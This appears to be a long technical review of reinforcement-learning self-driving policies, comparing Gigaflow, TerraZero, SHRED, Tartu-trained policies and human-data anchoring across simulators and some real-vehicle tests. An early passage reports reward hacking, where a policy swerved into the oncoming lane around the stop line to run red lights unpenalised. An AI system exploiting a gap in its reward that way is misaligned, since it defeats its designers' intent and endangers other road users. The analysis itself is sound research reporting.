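Sisask and colleagues watched recordings of 110 red-light violations by the Transformer. About 84% came from a difference in how the training simulator and CARLA define a violation. In training, a car is penalised if it touches the stop line while the light is red. CARLA also counts a violation if the car has already crossed the line but is not fully inside the junction when the light turns red. A car that crosses on yellow can therefore obey the training rule and still lose 30% of its CARLA score.

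The other 16% were reward hacking. The stop line spans only the lane that enters the junction, so the car swerved into the oncoming lane, drove around the end of the line and ran the red light without a penalty. This is far more dangerous than disagreeing about yellow lights. If the 16% share holds on Longest6, this manoeuvre alone happened about 11 times as often as all of Gigaflow's red-light violations.

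Neither explanation is complete, because Gigaflow ran very few red lights even though, as far as Sisask and colleagues could tell, it modelled traffic lights in much the same way. Training on CARLA's own junctions may have helped Gigaflow, but the paper does not test this. Sisask and colleagues suggest an extra penalty for driving through a junction while the light is red, whichever lane the car uses.

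The reward had no term for stop signs. The Tartu map stores stop signs and yield signs as the same kind of line, and the researchers treated every line as a yield sign because yield signs are much more common there. In CARLA, the policy drove through stop signs. Of 117 violations, 62% happened when there was no other vehicle to give way to. In 24%, the car stopped for another vehicle, but before or after the sign. The remaining 14% were dangerous because the car did not stop when it should have given way.

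Other failures look more like a lack of experience. The policies left their planned route in 45% of CARLA runs, often by taking a wrong turn at a junction where stopped vehicles blocked the route. They got stuck in 17%. Some cars stopped halfway through a tight turn despite having enough room to finish it, and Sisask and colleagues suspect that such turns were unfamiliar. Others pulled out to overtake and met an oncoming vehicle, and both vehicles braked and stayed there. If copies of the policy had been driving both, one would probably have learned to give way.

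Practice on similar turns could fix the tight-turn failures, because a stuck car misses the reward for its remaining waypoints. The red-light trick would remain even with more practice, because the car loses no reward for it.

### Which rules emerged without a reward?

Sisask and colleagues also built test scenes on the Tartu map, where the roads and simulator were familiar, to see which traffic rules the Transformer had learned without being rewarded for them.

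The policy had learned to turn from the correct lane. In 128 scenes where the car started in the wrong lane for its turn, it failed to change lanes in time only once. Before right turns it usually moved over almost immediately, but before left turns it waited until one to three seconds before the turn. The reward plausibly explains why it failed so rarely, since a car that cuts across other lanes risks a collision and loses points for its heading.

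The policy had not learned which car has priority. In 63 scenes, a car on a main road and a car on a side road with a stop line would have collided if both had kept their speed. Copies of the policy drove both cars, and they never collided. But in 59% of the scenes, the car on the main road gave way even though it had priority. When the researchers hid the stop lines from the policy, its behaviour changed in only one scene.

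This fits Lerer and Peysakhovich's argument about private conventions. A human on the main road would expect the side-road car to wait, so the policy could cause a crash by going first.

When a pedestrian stood waiting at a crosswalk, the car stopped in 39% of 64 scenes. When the pedestrian was already crossing, the car stopped in 14% of scenes, passed behind them in 71%, and passed in front of them in 15%. Pedestrians in the training simulator follow fixed paths and never hesitate or turn back, so passing close behind one is safer there than on a street.

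Sisask and colleagues could add a penalty for driving past someone who is waiting to cross. Yielding at a stop line is harder to reward, because a designer can only reward behavior that the simulator can check, and they have not found a general way to compute whether a car gave way.

### When the car responds differently

In their early experiments, the agents took sharp curves at speeds no real car could manage. PufferDrive's basic vehicle model lets the steering angle determine the car's path at any speed, as if the tyres could never slip. On a real road, a car going round a curve of radius R can reach a speed of at most about

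v = √(μgR)

where μ is the friction coefficient between tyres and road, and g is gravity, 9.81 metres per second squared. For a 15-metre curve and a μ of 1, the limit is about 12 metres per second, or 44 km/h. In the unmodified simulator, a car could take the same curve at 20 metres per second. Because discounting favours haste, training pushes the policy towards any physically impossible shortcut the simulator allows.

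Sisask and colleagues added a friction limit and drew the friction coefficient μ at random between 0.7 and 1.3 for each vehicle. A car that enters a curve too fast now drifts wide of the path it steered for. The policy cannot observe its vehicle's μ, so it has to leave a margin.

They also multiplied every steering and acceleration command by hidden factors between 0.9 and 1.1, fixed for each vehicle. Without this variation, the policies made no meaningful progress in CARLA because they steered too much or too little. Commands in CARLA do not set the steering angle and acceleration directly, and the cars respond in a more complicated way.

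A policy comes to depend on such details because they never vary in training. If a given command always turns the car by the same amount, the policy can learn which commands complete a left turn and rarely needs to correct an error. In a car whose steering responds 10% more strongly, the commands for a 90-degree turn produce a turn of about 99 degrees. After another 20 metres, the car is 3 metres off course, nearly the width of a lane. The policy still observes the car's position at every step, but it had little training in recovering from such errors, and its corrections also assume the old steering.

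If the wheels take a few tenths of a second to respond, a policy trained with instant steering steers further because the car has not turned yet. The car then turns too far, the policy steers back, and the car begins to weave.

Random factors make memorising exact commands useless, so the policy has to learn from how the car moves. The Deep Sets network can use its memory to estimate how strongly its car responds. The Transformer has no memory, so it can only keep correcting its current position and heading. It still drove further along the CARLA routes than the Deep Sets network, so memory does not seem essential for coping with variation of this size.

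Many simulators simplify the car further than PufferDrive's basic model does, by leaving out the controls. The 2026 policy of Cornelisse and colleagues chooses the car's next position and heading directly and never learns to operate a steering wheel, so a real car would need a separate controller to carry out its choices.

### Driving in a new city

*Learning to Drive in New Cities Without Human Demonstrations*, by Wang, Rahmani and colleagues, tests a change of map and driving side within one simulator. They trained a policy to imitate human drivers in 3,200 recorded scenes from Boston, then tested it in Singapore, where people drive on the left. It reached its goal in only 42% of cases. A policy trained on the same number of Singapore scenes reached 55%, so the change of city explains only part of the failure, and imitation from so few recordings works poorly even in the city where they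 were made.

Wang and colleagues then adapted the Boston policy to Singapore without any recordings of drivers there. They took the city's lane map, speed limits and typical traffic density, generated random starting positions and goals, and trained copies of the policy together for a billion steps. They used the three-indicator reward from the 2025 self-play experiment and added a penalty to keep the policy close to the original imitation policy.

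The adapted policies reached 87–94% of their goals. The higher success rates came with slightly less realistic driving, but even the least realistic of these policies scored 0.757 on the Waymo realism score, up from 0.680 before adaptation. The failures show where the gain came from:

| Outcome in Singapore | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Missed the goal | 57.7% | 7.7% |
| Missed it after leaving the road | 36.0% | 0.9% |
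| Missed it after a collision | 3.9% | 0.7% |
| Ran out of time, with neither | 20.5% | 6.5% |

(A car that both collided and left the road counts in both rows.) Most of the improvement came from cars leaving unfamiliar roads less often. In the opposite direction, from Singapore to Boston, adaptation cut the failure rate from 63% to 14%. In one scene from that test, a car kept to the left in Boston, as it had learned to in Singapore, and hit an oncoming car head-on after 3.6 seconds. After adaptation, all four cars in the same scene kept right and reached their goals.

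To test whether the gain came from the new map or just from more self-play, Wang and colleagues gave another copy of the Boston policy the same kind of training in Boston. This copy also improved in Singapore, but its success rate levelled off well below that of the policy adapted on Singapore's map. This result and the 2025 experiment with goals placed behind cars both suggest that a correct reward is not enough if training leaves out situations the policy will encounter.

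In their work on TerraZero, by contrast, Wu and colleagues report that the choice of training maps made little difference to realism scores. They trained five policies on different sets of maps, from five invented CARLA towns to the whole of nuPlan, and tested each on Waymo scenes and on the four nuPlan cities. Averaged over these tests, the policies' realism scores ranged only from 0.720 to 0.731. In Singapore, a policy trained only on American cities scored 0.747, and one whose training included Singapore scored 0.748.

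Several differences could explain the disagreement. Wu and colleagues' policies never imitated human drivers, so they had no learned preference for the right-hand side to overcome, whereas the extra penalty in Wang and colleagues' method kept their policy close to the behaviour it had learned for Boston. Wu and colleagues also randomised far more of the simulation, and they credit this for the result. But their five policies differ in their maps, not in the amount of randomisation, so comparing them cannot confirm that explanation.

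Wu and colleagues also use a different reward, which penalises driving against the lane's direction. In Singapore, following the lane's direction puts a car on the left, so a policy can learn the correct side from the same term in both countries. The three-indicator reward has no such term, so a policy trained with it has to learn which side to drive on from imitation or from a habit shared among copies of itself. An engineered term may help a policy transfer if it refers to the local map instead of a fixed habit, though neither study tests this term separately.

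The two studies also measured different things, and a realism score can stay almost constant while the share of goals reached changes a lot. In Wang and colleagues' results, the policies with the highest success and those with the highest realism differed by 7 percentage points in success but by only 0.012 in realism. Wu and colleagues also found little difference in safety between training maps, but they tested each policy in only about 100 scenes per city, among replayed cars that could not react.

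### Tests on real vehicles

There is little evidence from real roads on how reward-trained policies perform. Delavari and colleagues found that the overwhelming majority of the driving studies they reviewed were done entirely in simulation, and Sisask and colleagues have not yet tested their policy on a real car. Most published tests with real cars took place on closed tracks or at low speed.

Steinecker, Bienemann and colleagues (2025), in *Dynamics-Decoupled Trajectory Alignment*, argue that no simulator can model a real car exactly, because the car's response changes with tyre temperature and pressure, the road surface and the load. Their policy therefore controls only a virtual car, in a simple simulator that runs while the real car drives, and a conventional controller makes the real car follow the virtual one. The virtual car pauses for a step if the real car falls too far behind, and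 takes two steps at once if the real car gets ahead. With this method, a real car followed a 1.9-kilometre closed route at up to about 40 km/h, but its only task was to follow a path that a human had already driven.

In *MILER*, the same group (Steinecker, Trescher and colleagues, 2026) trained a policy for a harder task, off-road driving, using a billion samples from simulated maps. They based their reward on the progress reward of Jaeger and colleagues, but subtracted separate penalties for unsafe speed and rough driving. They used no discounting, to avoid rewarding haste. They also phased in the penalties over the first 2% of training so that the policy would not learn to stand still. Knox and colleagues had proposed something similar for collision penalties.

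The policy drove two vehicles of different weight and length at up to 33.6 km/h around a 3-kilometre track with trees, barriers, hairpin bends and tall grass, but no moving traffic. Together they covered 17.3 of the planned 18 kilometres (three laps each) without human intervention. One vehicle stopped on its last lap because, in rain and failing light, its perception system made a gap look too narrow to drive through.

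When the researchers sent the policy's commands directly to one of the vehicles, the vehicle sometimes weaved and reacted late. It failed to take the first curve, drove towards an obstacle and stopped in front of it. The 17.3 kilometres are therefore evidence for the policy and the controller together.

Perception also affected the difference in speed between the two vehicles. On a simpler track, the difference averaged 0.32 metres per second when each vehicle used its own sensors and 0.15 when both received the same map-based picture of the road.

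Huang, Wan and colleagues (2026), in *Sim2Real-AD*, used a real vehicle to compare two rewards. Both policies learned in CARLA from a reward that compares camera images with written descriptions of good and bad driving. One reward also had a hazard term, for which a larger vision-language model judges scenes with obstacles or pedestrians. Software on a Ford electric van turned its camera images into the kind of overhead map the policies had trained on, and converted their chosen speed and curvature into pedal and steering commands. Each policy made 20 attempts at each of three tasks:

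| Task | Successes with the hazard term | Successes without it |
|---|---|---|
| Follow another vehicle | 18 | 14 |
| Get past a stationary obstacle | 16 | 5 |
| Stop at a stop sign | 15 | 2 |

At the stop sign, the safety driver intervened in 4 of 20 attempts with the hazard term and 16 of 20 without it. Huang and colleagues explain that the simpler reward did not encourage the policy to slow down early for the sign or for a pedestrian. This agrees with the Tartu result that a policy may not learn a rule its reward omits. The difference in car-following could be due to chance. All the tests took place on one day at no more than 15 km/h, and 15 successes in 20 attempts are compatible with a true success rate from about 51% to 91%.

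*DriveZero* is the only one of these projects to report driving in dense city traffic. Xiaomi's team put the reward-trained policy on a small fleet and demonstrated it on a crowded urban road. They trained this version on the company's own driving logs, added the errors of real perception systems, and used self-play, in which copies of the policy control some of the other cars. Self-play had brought little benefit on nuPlan, but they expected it to prepare the policy better for drivers who react. They report neither the distance driven nor the number of interventions, so these drives cannot be used to estimate safety.

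The largest field test had the narrower aim of smoothing out stop-and-go traffic. *Field Deployment of Multi-Agent Reinforcement Learning Based Variable Speed Limit Controllers* (2024) reports that Jang and colleagues put reward-trained controllers on 100 vehicles on a Nashville motorway in November 2022. *Traffic Smoothing Controllers for Autonomous Vehicles Using Deep Reinforcement Learning* (2024) describes a controller for the same purpose, trained in a single-lane simulator. Such a controller does not have to turn left across traffic or decide who goes first at a junction.

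None of these road tests used the three-indicator reward, and none is long enough to measure a crash rate. Even if every kilometre were an independent test, 17.3 kilometres without an intervention would be compatible with a true rate of one intervention every 6 kilometres. A policy would have to drive about 74,000 kilometres on comparable roads without a crash before anyone could conclude with 95% confidence that it crashes no more often than San Francisco's human ride-hail drivers, who crash once every 24,800 kilometres.

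## Does randomising the reward and the simulated world help policies transfer?

Gigaflow drove far better in CARLA and Waymax than the policies trained on the map of Tartu, although both systems learned by self-play and randomised their reward weights. *Robust Autonomy Emerges from Self-Play* (Cusumano-Towner, Hafner and colleagues, 2025) describes how Gigaflow combined two kinds of variation. Domain randomisation randomly changes features of the simulator during training, such as the size of the cars or the timing of the traffic lights, in the hope that a new road or vehicle will look to the policy like one more variant. Reward conditioning draws random reward weights for each car and gives them to the policy as an input.

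### How Gigaflow varies its drivers

In Gigaflow, one network controls every moving road user, from pedestrians to lorries. At the start of each episode, each road user is assigned its own reward weights, sampled at random from the ranges below.

| Term | What it does | Weight |
|---|---|---|
| Goal | Rewards each waypoint and the final destination | Fixed at 1, but the car must get within 2 to 12 m |
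| Collision | Penalises hitting anyone | 0 to 3, plus 0.1 per m/s of speed |
| Off-road | Penalises leaving the road | 0 to 3 |
| Red lights | Penalises crossing the stop line on red | 0 to 1 |
| Comfort | Penalises breaking limits on acceleration and jerk | 0 to 0.1 per limit |
| Lane direction | Penalises driving against the traffic | 0.00025 to 0.025 per second, and more at speed |
| Lane position | Penalises each metre from a preferred line | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second; the line itself varies by 0.5 m either way |
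| Reversing | Penalises driving backwards | 0.00025 to 0.0075 per second |
| Speed | Rewards moving forwards | Fixed at 0.0025 per second |
| Time | Penalises time spent moving | Fixed at 0.000025 per second |

The number of terms is nine if the two lane terms count as one. These ranges produce very different drivers. In a minute of driving against the traffic at 10 metres per second, the car with the smallest penalty loses about 0.015 points and the car with the largest loses more than 16. Reaching a goal earns 1 point.

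Each car sees its own weights and the position, size and velocity of nearby road users, but not their weights or goals.

### How Gigaflow varies the world

The cars train on eight maps derived from CARLA's, with 136 kilometres of road in total. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues stretch, skew and mirror these maps to make 128 versions. Mirroring a map turns right-hand traffic into left-hand traffic, which would have prepared the policy for nuPlan's scenes in Singapore.

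Each simulated world holds up to 150 agents, between 0.8 and 7 metres long. Their response to steering and throttle varies from 0.8 to 1.25 times the normal value. The policy also receives these factors as input, whereas the Tartu policies did not. This lets the policy adapt to the car it is driving, but the right values then have to be estimated for a real car.

Every traffic light has its own random timing, and a fifth of episodes have no working lights. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues also limit red lights to ten seconds, because discounting might otherwise teach cars to run them. In tests, the policy still waited at much longer red lights.

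Finally, the simulation includes bad drivers. Up to 5% of agents occasionally fail to see other vehicles, and up to 10% occasionally brake hard for no reason. Between lapses these agents drive normally, so the others cannot identify them in advance. The policy learns from encountering the bad drivers, but not from the bad drivers' own experience.

Training covered 1.6 billion kilometres, or about 9,500 years of driving.

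### Results on three benchmarks

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested a single policy zero-shot on all three benchmarks and compared it with the best earlier systems they could find:

| Test | Gigaflow | Best earlier system |
|---|---|---|
| CARLA, Leaderboard 1.0 routes (driving score) | 93 | 90 |
| CARLA, LAV routes (driving score) | 99 | 92 |
| CARLA, Longest6 (driving score) | 92 | 83 |
| nuPlan, Val14 with IDM traffic (score) | 93.8 | 92.2 |
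| Waymax with IDM traffic (scenes with a collision) | 0.43% | 4.6% |

The earlier CARLA system is a hand-written driver that, like Gigaflow, reads exact positions from the simulator. Its score on the LAV routes varied by 9 points between runs, so the 7-point gap there is uncertain. In Waymax, Gigaflow collided less often than a car that repeated the human driver's path (0.61%), and drove 7% further in total.

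The researchers watched every collision in nuPlan and Waymax, and attribute none of the 15 in nuPlan to the policy. In nine, another road user appeared inside the car or the simulator had set up the scene wrongly. In Waymax, they blame the policy for five of the 187 collisions across 44,097 scenes. Most of the rest came from IDM cars, some of which swerved into the policy's car, or from scenes that began with a collision. The researchers were judging their own policy, but they published the videos. If they are right, both tests are too flawed to show much further improvement in safety.

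The policy did better on safety than on driving like a human. On the 2023 version of the Waymo realism score, it got 0.62, compared with 0.72 for human recordings and 0.50 for a policy that never moves.

### Three million kilometres between incidents

The paper reports that Gigaflow's cars averaged more than 3 million kilometres, or 17.5 years of driving, before a collision or road departure. Human drivers in the United States average about 829,000 kilometres per police-reported crash.

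The conditions were much easier than in training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues gave every car the same cautious weights, including the maximum penalties for collisions, leaving the road and running red lights. They removed the noise from the cars' movements, restored regular traffic lights and cut the number of cars to 50 per world. They also let the policy decide 15 times a second instead of about three, and made vehicles appear 10 centimetres larger on each side.

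The figure therefore measures how reliably careful copies of one policy drive together on familiar kinds of road. Such reliability is useful for simulating traffic, but the figure does not predict how often the policy would crash among human drivers.

### Why might reward conditioning help?

Consider our left turn. In ordinary self-play, the policy may never meet an oncoming driver who refuses to brake.

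In Gigaflow, the oncoming car may have a collision weight of 2.9 or 0.1, and the turning car cannot see which. Turning early works with some drivers but causes crashes with others, and those crashes lower its average return. PPO then makes early turns less likely unless the gap is wide enough for both kinds of driver. The policy has no memory and does not see other cars' acceleration, so it cannot easily wait for a sign that the other driver has started to brake and has to rely on the gap and the speeds at that moment.

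The network also learns how its driving should change with its reward weights, so after training a user can choose a driving style by setting those inputs. For example, lowering the red-light weight makes the policy more likely to run a red light. Training can therefore include reckless drivers even if the user only wants a careful one.

Whether a few reckless drivers change the policy's behaviour depends on how much waiting reduces the reward. Suppose 5% of oncoming drivers would not brake. With the usual discounting and weights of +1 for the goal and −1 for a crash, turning at once is better than waiting up to a crash risk of 14%, so the policy should still go. Gigaflow uses a discount factor of 0.999 and steps of 0.3 seconds. Waiting four seconds then reduces the goal reward by only 1.3%, and the acceptable risk falls to about 0.7%, so the policy should wait. Varying how other drivers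 behave may therefore work best when combined with a discount factor close to 1.

The collision weight matters less in this example. If a crash ends the trip, raising the penalty from 1 to 3.5 lowers the acceptable risk only from 0.7% to 0.3%, because missing the goal is already a large loss compared with a short wait.

Cusumano-Towner and colleagues found something similar when they drove nuPlan scenes with 200 random sets of weights and grouped the resulting paths. The preferred position in the lane explained most of the variation, followed by how close the car had to get to its goal. The collision weight was not among the six most important parameters. This method would barely detect rare crashes, but it suggests Gigaflow's drivers differ more in where they drive than in how much risk they accept.

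### What does it cost?

Reward conditioning replaces each weight with a range that someone has to choose, and Gigaflow has ten such ranges. If they are too narrow, the traffic becomes as uniform as in ordinary self-play, and if they are too wide, the roads may fill with cars that even a good driver could not avoid. The user still has to pick one set of weights for the finished car.

This last choice comes after training, so trying different weights with a conditioned policy only takes another test run, rather than the new training run that fixed weights normally require. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues suggest adjusting the weights until the car drives as much as possible like recordings of an ideal human driver, but they did not try this.

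A full training run took just under ten days on eight GPUs and cost at most about $8,000, at the paper's rate of less than $5 per million kilometres. Building a simulator that is fast and accurate enough is probably harder than paying for the computing. Once the policy rarely crashed, simulator bugs caused many of the remaining failures. For example, some cars "left the road" through gaps of less than a millimetre between neighbouring lanes. The team repeatedly trained policies, watched their failures and fixed the bugs they found.

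The learning algorithm also contributed. Most driving is routine, and PPO learns little from actions that turn out as well as expected. Gigaflow discards these samples, about 80% of the total, which raised training speed from 0.53 to 1.2 million steps a second. In an experiment with about 30% of the full computing budget, a version without this filter levelled off at a clearly lower score on CARLA's LAV routes. It also ran out of time on up to 5% of its goals in self-play. Neither the reward nor the variety of the simulated world explains these differences.

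### TerraZero adds scripted trouble

TerraZero, which Wu and colleagues built at Applied Intuition, keeps most of Gigaflow's reward terms and ranges but gives all its learned drivers the same fixed penalties for running red lights and stop signs, so none has a weaker incentive to obey them. Much of the unpredictability comes instead from the scripted road users, such as the IDM cars, which switch between cautious and assertive driving, sometimes in the middle of an episode.

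TerraZero varies the car's response to its controls more than Gigaflow does, from half to one and a half times the normal value. It also hides the goal from 30% of the learning vehicles, so they practise following the road without a destination.

On Val14, TerraZero beat Gigaflow by only 0.4 points. It scored slightly higher for avoiding at-fault collisions (99.0 against 98.4) and for keeping enough time to collision (95.6 against 93.8), but it made slightly less progress. On interPlan's 80 scenes, it scored 70.9, against 63.7 for the best earlier planner, which compares 60 hand-designed options at every step. TerraZero scored 71.3 on a larger set of 335 interPlan scenes, so the result does not depend on the small sample. On that larger set, it was weakest on progress (67 out of 100) and scored 95.5 for avoiding at-fault collisions.

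Wu and colleagues used one network for both benchmarks but set its reward and vehicle inputs separately for each. This is a legitimate use of reward conditioning, and it required no retraining. But if they chose the settings by trying them on the test scenes, some of the lead could come from that choice. TerraZero uses the usual discount factor of 0.99 at ten steps a second, so a high score on these tests doesn't require Gigaflow's weaker discounting of future rewards.

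Average scores in Wu and colleagues' transfer study were similar across training maps, but there was one sizeable difference on Waymo scenes. There, a policy trained on Waymo maps scored 0.745 for realism and one trained on nuPlan maps scored 0.713. That gap is about three times as large as the one between the best and worst averages. In a fuller test with different policies, which controlled pedestrians and cyclists as well as vehicles, the gap was smaller, at 0.740 against 0.733.

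The fuller test also included a self-play policy that other researchers had trained on a task reward alone, without human data. Its vehicles collided in 3.8% of cases, compared with 0.6% for TerraZero, and its realism score was 0.710. But that policy started from recorded scenes and trained in a different system, so TerraZero's richer reward is only one possible reason for the difference.

### SHRED gives each kind of road user its own reward

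Gigaflow models pedestrians as very small vehicles with a car's reward. *SHRED* (Chang, Wu and colleagues, 2026) used TerraZero's simulator to train vehicles, pedestrians and cyclists with different rewards and ways of moving. The three types share the part of the network that processes the scene, but each has its own memory and outputs.

| | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|
| Collision weight | 2 to 4, doubled for hitting a pedestrian | 0.5 to 2 | 1 to 3 |
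| Where to travel | Penalties for leaving the road, the lane's centre or its direction | Penalty for walking on the road away from a crossing | Looser lane terms and a bonus for riding near the edge |
| Speed above which a penalty applies | None | 1.5 to 2.5 m/s | 5 to 8 m/s |

Vehicles in SHRED have a collision weight of at least 2, whereas Gigaflow and TerraZero include drivers with weights close to 0. None of the three papers compares these ranges directly, so it is unclear whether including drivers this reckless helps.

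Chang and colleagues did test the separate rewards. They removed parts of the design and measured realism on Waymo scenes:

| Version | All | Vehicles | Pedestrians | Cyclists |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Full SHRED | 0.721 | 0.742 | 0.724 | 0.672 |
| Everyone moves like a pedestrian | 0.718 | 0.739 | 0.723 | 0.665 |
| Everyone has the vehicle reward | 0.714 | 0.733 | 0.711 | 0.663 |
| Both, with one shared network | 0.686 | 0.699 | 0.708 | 0.668 |
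| No random starting positions and goals | 0.711 | 0.725 | 0.718 | 0.676 |

Giving every agent the vehicle reward lowered the overall score by only 0.007. The vehicles' score fell by 0.009, although their reward had not changed. Unless this drop is due to chance, the vehicles must have been affected indirectly, either through the behaviour of the pedestrians and cyclists around them or through the shared part of the network. The much larger drop in the fourth row is harder to interpret, because that version also lacks the separate network parts.

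The experiment shows a small benefit from rewards suited to each type of road user. It does not test the effect of randomising the weights, since they still varied within each type.

SHRED's policy also drives well as a planner. On interPlan's 80 scenes it scored 67.5, compared with 54.2 for a version that trained among scripted pedestrians and no cyclists. Chang and colleagues attribute the difference to the learned pedestrians and cyclists. On the 335-scene set, however, the scores were much closer, at 70.1 and 66.7. If the larger set includes the original 80 scenes, the average gain on the other 255 was less than half a point.

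TerraZero's planner also trained among scripted pedestrians, yet it scored higher than SHRED on both sets, which is a further reason for caution. Learned pedestrians may help, but sufficiently varied scripted ones seem to work at least as well on this benchmark.

Chang and colleagues acknowledge that behaviour missing from their reward and simulator, such as richer right-of-way conventions, may not emerge through self-play. Randomising the weights changes how much each existing reward term counts for each car, but it doesn't add missing rules.

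### Was it the reward, the randomisation or the scale?

Gigaflow's policy improved with more training. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues tested copies of the policy saved during training on a road where an accident forces several lanes into one. After 100 million steps, cars left their lanes and crashed. After 5 billion, they could merge, but those furthest from the open lane usually failed. All the cars got through reliably only after 100 billion steps. The policy needed a trillion steps for a harder test, in which three streams of traffic merge without lights and some cars have to turn left across others.

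But scale may not explain everything. BehaviorBench's three-indicator policies also trained for 100 billion steps, and their extra collisions in IDM traffic did not steadily decline. Scale could still be the answer, because Gigaflow took ten times as many steps and each was three times as long, giving it about 30 times as much experience in simulated time.

Randomising the reward weights is not enough by itself to make a policy transfer well. The Tartu policies were trained with randomised weights but still performed far worse than Gigaflow. They had at most a fifteenth of its driving experience and a much smaller network. BehaviorBench's reward-conditioned policy caused almost as many collisions among IDM cars as the three-indicator policy did.

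The direct test would be to train Gigaflow or TerraZero with fixed reward weights and everything else unchanged. Neither Wu and colleagues nor Chang and colleagues report such a run. Cusumano-Towner and colleagues chart how several design features affected their benchmark errors, but they do not discuss how much the randomised reward contributed.

The evidence for randomising the world is slightly better. Without random starting positions and goals, SHRED's realism score fell by 0.010, more than it fell when every agent had the vehicle reward. However, Chang and colleagues do not report how much these scores vary between training runs, and they did not test how well this version drove as a planner.

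More researchers can now run experiments at this scale. TerraZero simulates 2.8 million steps a second on eight GPUs, so it could match Gigaflow's 9,500 years of driving in about 12 days. Gigaflow's steps are longer, and with sample filtering it simulates slightly more driving time per second than TerraZero. Wu and colleagues describe TerraZero as much faster than any other driving simulator, but they list Gigaflow's speed without filtering.

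## Can a little human driving data replace reward tuning?

Gigaflow requires someone to choose ten ranges of reward weights. Self-play without human data can also leave a policy with conventions that human drivers don't share. In June 2026, Cornelisse and colleagues proposed keeping the three-indicator reward and learning the rest, such as how fast people drive and who lets whom pass, from recordings of human driving. They used as little as 30 minutes of recordings.

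### How the method works

The first step is behaviour cloning. The researchers take 200 nine-second Waymo scenes and keep only the path of the car that made each recording, because its position is the most accurate and an expert driver was at the wheel. Since the recordings contain positions but no actions, the researchers work out the displacement and change of heading that would carry the car from each position to the next. A network then learns to predict these actions from what the car could observe.

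The resulting clone drives poorly. In log replay, it reached its goal without colliding or leaving the road in only 37% of new scenes. Small errors put it in positions the recorded drivers were never in, where it makes larger errors.

The researchers then freeze the clone, which they call the anchor, and train a new policy by self-play for 20 billion steps with the three-indicator reward. Training also penalises the policy for choosing actions with different probabilities from the anchor's. It minimises

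loss = PPO loss + λ · average of D(τ‖π), where D(τ‖π) = Σ τ(a) · ln[τ(a)/π(a)]

Here τ(a) is the probability that the anchor gives to action a, π(a) is the probability that the policy gives it, and the sum runs over all actions. D is the Kullback–Leibler (KL) divergence, which is zero when the two sets of probabilities match. The weight λ is 0.075.

Suppose the anchor waits at our left turn with probability 0.9 and goes with probability 0.1. If the policy goes half the time, D is 0.9 · ln(0.9/0.5) + 0.1 · ln(0.1/0.5) = 0.37. If it goes 99% of the time, D is 3.8. The penalty therefore rises steeply as the policy stops doing something that human drivers usually do, but the policy can still change moderately if that earns more reward.

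The average covers the situations that the policy reaches in self-play, not those in the recordings. The policy therefore gets feedback at every step, while the reward is zero on most steps. But the anchor often has to extrapolate, because 30 minutes of driving contains few of the situations that arise in 20 billion steps. The reward can correct a bad extrapolation only if it leads to a crash, a road departure or a missed goal.

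### What 30 minutes of driving changed

Cornelisse and colleagues tested the policies on 10,000 unseen scenes among replayed human drivers:

| Human data for the anchor | At-fault collisions | Left the road |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2.1% | 0.6% |
| 30 minutes | 0.7% | 1.4% |
| 3 hours | 0.6% | 1.2% |
| 30 hours | 0.8% | 1.1% |

With 30 minutes of human driving data, at-fault collisions fell by two thirds, but the policy left the road about twice as often. More data made no clear difference to collisions. The combined rate of the two failures fell only from 2.7% without human data to 2.1% with 30 minutes of it. The recordings may be part of the reason the policy left the road more often. When the human drivers' own actions were replayed, rounded to the choices available to the policy, the cars left the road in 1.2% of cases.

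The remaining collisions were less severe. The researchers estimated how much each impact changed the car's velocity. The change exceeded 15 miles per hour (24 km/h), above which the risk of serious injury rises substantially, in 23.3% of collisions without human data and 2.0% with it. The number of these severe collisions fell from 40 or 50 to one. The largest change in velocity fell from 14.8 to 7.4 metres per second. The paper also gives averages of 2.10 metres per second without human data and 1.78 with it, but the first cannot be right, because the shares of collisions above 1, 5 and 15 miles per hour imply an average of at least 2.5.

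Slower driving probably explains much of this. Discounting favors policies that finish quickly, and adding human data lengthened the average episode from 38 steps (3.8 seconds) to 64, which substantially reduced the policy's discounted reward.

The policy's position along the route also came closer to the human driver's, with the average error falling from 13.3 to 5.6 metres and the sideways error from 2.4 to 1.3 metres. In the researchers' videos, the policy with human data keeps a greater distance, avoids cutting in and yields at junctions.

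The Waymo realism score rose from 0.680 to 0.725, again with no further gain from more data. SMART, the imitation model, scored 0.755 after training on 52 days of recordings, about 2,500 times as much data. But SMART caused more collisions among replayed drivers (1.6%), and it collided in 6% of cases when driving among copies of itself.

### Training scenes matter more than human data

Besides the 30 minutes of human driving data, the method uses recordings of human traffic to set up its self-play scenes. The recordings supply the road layout and each vehicle's starting position, speed and destination. The main experiment used 50,000 scenes, cut from about 125 hours of traffic. This information is easier to get than clean records of expert driving, but it still gives the policy information about where people drive and where they want to go.

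Cornelisse and colleagues varied the number of training scenes from 10 to 50,000. Without human driving data, at-fault collisions fell from 14% to between 0.5% and 1% as scenes were added. These figures appear to come from traffic made up of copies of the policy, since the same policy caused collisions in 2.1% of scenes when the other vehicles replayed recorded human driving. In replay, the collision rate fell from 25.2% to about 2%. When training was anchored to 30 minutes of human driving data, at-fault collisions in replay fell from 14% to 0.7%.

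They also tested every policy on the 200 of 10,000 scenes in which the recording car's path crossed other paths most often. The table shows at-fault collision rates on these hardest scenes, with the other cars either replayed or driven by IDM.

| Training scenes | Replay, no human data | Replay, 30 minutes | IDM, no human data | IDM, 30 minutes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 46.2% | 34.6% | 42.8% | 33.1% |
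| 100 | 29.9% | 18.0% | 28.9% | 16.8% |
| 1,000 | 7.6% | 5.9% | 5.8% | 4.4% |
| 10,000 | 4.1% | 2.4% | 3.2% | 3.5% |
| 50,000 | 4.9% | 2.6% | 3.8% | 2.8% |

In replay, training on 10,000 scenes instead of 10 cut collisions by a factor of 11 without any human driving data. Adding the anchor cut them by a fifth to a half. Human data doesn't make up for a lack of varied scenes. A policy trained with the anchor on 100 scenes caused more than twice as many collisions as one trained without it on 1,000 scenes.

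Even the best policies performed poorly on the hardest scenes. With 50,000 training scenes, the policy trained with 30 minutes of human data had an at-fault collision rate of 2.6% in replay, nearly four times its rate on ordinary scenes. The rate was 2.8% with three hours of data and 2.1% with 30 hours. According to the paper, dense interactions are rare in nine-second training scenes, and some replayed cars cut in so abruptly that no driver could have avoided them.

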